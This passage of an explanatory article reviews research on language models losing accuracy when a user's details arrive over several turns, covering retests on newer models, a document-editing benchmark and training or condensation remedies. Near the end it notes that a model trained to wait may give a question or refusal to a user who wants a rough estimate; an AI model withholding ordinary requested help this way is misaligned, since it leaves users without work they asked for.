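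Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini with a plain summary of the conversation, which scored 54.7, and with Mem0, a tool that stores facts about the user and retrieves them later, which scored 56.5. Both scored only slightly higher than an ordinary sharded conversation, at 53.6, and on Database the summary did worse. They conclude that remembering what a user wrote is not the same as understanding it. The result is also a reason to check what a chatbot writes when it is asked to consolidate a conversation.

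The Mediator's success fits both Liu and colleagues' explanation and the original one, because the assistant gets a clear request and also no longer sees its own wrong answers. Liu and colleagues could have separated these effects by pasting the user's messages together without rewriting them, but they report no such test. In the original study, GPT-4o-mini averaged 84.4 on the same four tasks when all the shards were listed in one message, about 10 points more than with the Mediator. The two experiments are not strictly comparable, since the list used the checked shards rather than the simulated user's rewordings. Still, a plain list of what the user wrote might work better than a rewrite.

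The experiment also can't show that models fail because individual users express themselves differently. All the conversations, including those the Refiner learned from, came from the same kind of simulated user, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that its logic is fairly uniform.

### How far the two accounts disagree

Liu and colleagues' account overlaps heavily with the original, although they present it as a correction. Laban and colleagues found only a modest loss of aptitude and also blamed premature assumptions, so neither group thinks that models have become unable to do the tasks. The two groups disagree mainly about the remedy. Laban and colleagues want companies to build models that are more reliable in conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that better training alone cannot close the gap, although they cite a training method designed to reduce it.

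Their defence of the model is much stronger for its first guess than for its later answers. Nobody can blame a model for not knowing about melting snowballs before the user mentions them, and many users would rather have a provisional answer than a string of questions. But if a model has every detail and still does worse because of its own earlier answers, that is a fault in the model, whatever the user left out at the start. How often this would happen with real people depends partly on how quickly they object to a wrong guess, and neither group tested that.

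## Do newer models still get lost, and can the gap be closed?

Models released since the study still tend to do worse when details arrive late, but the loss ranges from almost nothing to nearly half, depending on the model, the task and the test design. Results from the original test don't seem to be public for individual models in the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 families, so the study's 39% figure should not be applied to them.

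The conference version of the paper, published a year after the first version, reports results for the same 15 models. The blogger finisky's post about the award, *ICLR 2026 Outstanding Paper*, still calls them "frontier LLMs", although GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had several successors by then. ICLR's award committee had concerns about "dated models" but considered both the method and the conclusions relevant to the best current models. Its announcement cites no newer results in support. The claim about the method is safer, since a test can stay useful after its first scores are out of date.

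### Retests on newer models

Laban's team has since run the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the accuracy loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The 33% is presumably an average, like the 39%, despite the "up to" in the headline. If so, some models lost more.

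The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes a comparison between the sharded and concatenated settings, whereas the 39% figure compares sharded with full. Against the concatenated setting, the original loss was about 36%.

Without the Mediator, GPT-5.2 lost 47% in Liu and colleagues' experiment on the four right-or-wrong tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking lost 36%, and the much older GPT-4o-mini lost 38%. These results are fairly comparable with the original. At least in this test, a newer model was not a safer choice.

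Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *MT-OSC*, ran GPT-5 on sharded conversations of six or more turns. It scored 96% on Code (GPT-4o scored 61%), 90% on Math (83%) and 64% on Actions (56%). They give no scores for the same tasks in a single message, but GPT-5 can have lost at most 4 points on Code. Its loss on Actions could be much larger. The Code result covers only short problems from one of the two benchmarks in the original task, but it fits The Decoder's report that newer models improved most on Python.

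Other researchers have kept using older models. *SeDT* (2026) reran three of the original tasks in May with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. *SCB* (2026) adapted the test to spoken conversation, and all four commercial systems scored 5 to 25 points lower in the sharded setting than in the concatenated one. But one of them, GPT-4o Realtime, scored higher in the sharded setting (76.6%) than with the original instruction (70.0%), so whether it got lost depends on which baseline is used.

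### Splitting up trivia questions

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, September 2026) included a more recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in its test. Handa and Azad split up trivia questions that require several facts, such as who wrote the novel behind the Stanley Kubrick film sampled on a certain album. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct one.

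GPT-5.6 Luna scored 42.6 with the original questions, 40.5 with all the shards in one message and 34.8 with the shards spread over several turns. It lost 18% overall, mostly because of the turns rather than the rewording. Google's Gemma 4 31B lost 7%. The trivia test produces smaller losses than the right-or-wrong tasks in the original study. GPT-4o-mini lost 8% on the trivia questions, compared with 42% on the earlier tasks, so the newer models' figures don't by themselves show progress from the original study's 39%.

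Handa and Azad also had the models answer using passages from a document collection. Across ten models and seven search methods, scores fell by 11.7% when each search used everything the user had written so far. Unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points, much the same pattern as in the original study. Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7 points on average, but its unreliability nearly doubled, which a test that reports only average scores could miss.

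### When users add details or change course

Tack and colleagues tested nine models in July 2026, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and three versions of GPT-5, but no Claude model. They built each conversation from a benchmark problem with a known answer by holding back some of its details, first giving wrong values for others, or putting a related task before it. Since every conversation ends with the original request, they could grade the last answer with the benchmark's own method.

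The scripted messages open with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". Unlike the original simulated user, this one does not choose its next detail to suit the model's question. Only the final answer counts, whereas the original study accepted a correct answer at any turn.

The table shows accuracy in percent for the two models that Tack and colleagues examined most closely. "Late details" means the user added information at two later points. "All changes" means two late details, two revisions and two changes of task in the same conversation.

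| Task | Model | One message | Late details | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | GPT-5.1 | 98 | 97 | 82 |
| Math | GPT-5.5 | 99 | 96 | 80.5 |
| Database questions | GPT-5.1 | 72 | 72 | 66 |
| Database questions | GPT-5.5 | 80 | 76 | 71 |
| Web search | GPT-5.1 | 49 | 45 | 34 |
| Web search | GPT-5.5 | 65 | 46 | 57 |
| Software engineering | GPT-5.1 | 72 | 50 | 0 |
| Software engineering | GPT-5.5 | 86 | 80 | 80 |

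Revealing details late most closely matches the sharded setting. There, GPT-5.1 lost about 10% and GPT-5.5 about 11%, averaging the relative losses over the four tasks as the original study did. On math problems from the same benchmark as the original Math task, GPT-5.5 lost 3%, while GPT-4.1 had lost 23%.

Some of this is probably real progress, but the new conversations are also easier in that the user needs only three messages to give all the details. When the researchers increased the number of late details in math problems, accuracy gradually fell for all four models tested. The samples are also small, with 100 database questions and 50 software tasks, so GPT-5.5's six-point loss on software amounts to three tasks.

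Easy problems may hide part of the gap. Some of the database questions include a hint explaining specialist knowledge. Removing these hints lowered GPT-5.5's score by 3.6% when it received everything in one message and by 9.0% in a conversation. A model that handles late details well in school math could still struggle with them in harder work.

Tack and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 after each turn of a math conversation what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time in conversations with two late details, 96% with two revisions and 82% with two changes of task. This is a problem for Liu and colleagues' theory that models get lost mainly because they fail to infer the user's intention. The theory may explain errors after a change of task, but GPT-5.1 seldom misunderstood a user who only added details.

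With all six changes, each of the nine models lost between 16 and 23% on math. The largest drops, in software engineering, need more caution. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 fell to zero there, which the researchers link to a limit of 100 tool calls per turn. Agents such as GPT-5.1 used up their calls, mostly by searching through code, so a zero may mean that a model ran out of calls even if it understood the user. The researchers doubled the limit for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, so DeepSeek's unchanged score of 76% can't be fairly compared with those zeros.

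The original study found that reasoning at length before replying did not help. But *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a separate benchmark of multi-turn dialogue, found that turning on a thinking mode improved scores by 7 to 14 points in all five model families that offered one. The gains were smallest on tasks where the model had to avoid acting too soon, a problem similar to the early answering that Laban and colleagues observed.

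### Damaged documents are a different problem

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) shares two authors with the original study, and readers could easily mistake it for an update. It tested 19 models on long series of edits to documents from 52 professional fields.

Each edit is paired with another that reverses it. In one example, the model is asked to split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then to merge them again in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document. The researchers repeated this process with such pairs until the model had made 20 edits, then measured how much of the original remained, using a separate scoring method for each field.

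Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 73.1% and GPT-5.4 kept 71.5%, an average loss of about 25%. Across all 19 models the loss was 50%, but 17 of them handled Python code without loss. Four GPT models scored another 6 points lower on average when given basic tools for editing files and running code.

None of this measures the multi-turn gap, because every edit takes place in a new session, with the complete instruction and the current documents in one message. The model never sees its earlier replies. Mistakes accumulate because each session starts with the file damaged in the previous one. The original study's advice to start a new chat with all the information would not prevent them, since every edit already begins that way.

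The newer models are far better at this than older ones (GPT-4o kept only 14.7%), but that doesn't show they handle details that come late any better.

### Training a model to match itself

A model that gets lost in a conversation can solve the same problem when it gets all the shards at once. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) uses the model's behaviour in that setting to teach it how to answer at the end of a conversation.

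The first stage trains the model on example conversations about math problems. While details are missing, the example replies put off answering, at first in general terms and later by asking for something specific, such as a missing price. Another model checks that the requested detail is both missing and necessary. Each example ends with a correct solution that the model being trained wrote when it had all the shards in one message.

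After this stage the model tends to hold back too much, even when it has everything it needs. The second stage addresses this by running two copies of the model on the same problem:

1. The "student" goes through the conversation one shard at a time and writes its own replies.
2. The "teacher", a copy of the original model, receives all the shards in one message and writes a solution.
3. Both copies then process the teacher's solution token by token. At each token, they assign probabilities to every possible next token.
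4. Training adjusts the student so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

For the snowball problem, the teacher would see Jay's rate, his target and the melting together, while the student would see them scattered among its own replies. Training pushes the student to give the teacher's solution about the same probability anyway. The quantity to minimise is the average, over all tokens in the solution, of the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

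JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)

Here p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. JS is zero when the two copies assign identical probabilities.

Chen and colleagues tried this on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. On the original study's Math task, accuracy in percent changed as follows:

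| Model | Concatenated, before training | Sharded, before | Sharded, after | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 76% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 75% |

The trained models thus reached 92 to 100% of what they had scored with everything in one message. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first stage of training raised the sharded score from 44.7 to 55.6, and the second raised it to 71.7. When the student trained on ready-made replies instead of its own, it reached only 60.0. The four larger models' single-message scores stayed within 4.4 points of their earlier values, but Llama 3.2 3B dropped from 60.2 to 52.6 in the concatenated setting.

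A small amount of extra training also produced large gains on Database and Actions. On Actions, Phi-4 rose from 29.9 to 89.0, well above the 67.3 it had scored with all the shards in one message. Part of this gain has little to do with conversation. Chen and colleagues explain that the original model often broke the strict format the grader required, and the extra training fixed this.

These results count against Liu and colleagues' claim that better training alone cannot close the gap. Methods without training, such as telling a model to wait until it had every detail or having a judge block its early answers, helped little by comparison and sometimes made things worse.

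Chen and colleagues did not test the method on frontier models or with real users. They used only about 100 test problems per task, and the simulated user always cooperated. In a small extra test, the user gave false values and corrected them later, and the trained Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as before. The method may also be less pleasant to use than its scores suggest, because a user who wants a rough estimate early will get a question or a refusal instead.

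### Condensing the history in the background

Singh and colleagues propose shortening the conversation that the chat model reads, without changing the model itself. After four exchanges, a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, condenses them into one user message and one reply. It does this during the fifth exchange, so the user doesn't have to wait. From the sixth turn on, the chat model reads the condensed pair plus any newer exchanges. The process repeats as the conversation grows.

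Handwritten examples show the condensing model what to keep word for word, what to combine and what to leave out. A simple rule, the Decider, stops the model from condensing if the user has written a lot and the assistant's replies overlap heavily. Without this rule, scores on Data-to-text and Summary fell by roughly 40 to 50%.

In one math problem, Elvis drives west for five hours, and the chat model assumes a speed of 60 miles per hour before the user gives one. An ordinary summary mixed the resulting 300 miles into the information the user had given. The new method kept the guess out of the user's information, but the 300 miles still appeared in the condensed reply.

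With Llama 3.3 70B as the chat model, accuracy on the four right-or-wrong tasks rose by 1 to 6 points, but the change in performance across all ten datasets was not statistically significant (p = 0.118). The reduction in the amount of text was statistically significant (p = 0.009) and reached 72% in ten-turn conversations.

The researchers then tested 13 chat models on conversations with at least six turns. Average accuracy rose from 80% to 83%, and GPT-5's from 85% to 89%. The paper describes the improvement as consistent across models, but one of OpenAI's open-weight models dropped from 77% to 76%. On a task where users ask a series of questions about a document, average ratings fell from 8.7 to 8.0 out of 10.

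Singh and colleagues did not run the tasks in a single message, so their results can't show how much of the multi-turn gap remains. The method also condenses the history too late to help in short conversations. Jay's snowball problem has five shards, so the conversation would end before the model read a condensed history, yet GPT-4o already became much less reliable with two shards. GPT-5 was a frontier model when it came out in 2025, but the study includes none of the latest models and no real users.

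It is also unclear whether a system should always remove the assistant's old replies. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, keeping only the user's messages reduced errors the model itself had introduced, but on another type of task, the assistant's replies helped the model retain constraints that were easy to overlook.

In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine training with condensation by teaching a model to keep a short running memory of the conversation. They trained it only on sharded school math, but it also improved on harder math and on questions about long texts. Models trained with the memory did better than models trained with the full history, even when both could read the full history during the test, so shorter input can't be the only reason for the improvement.
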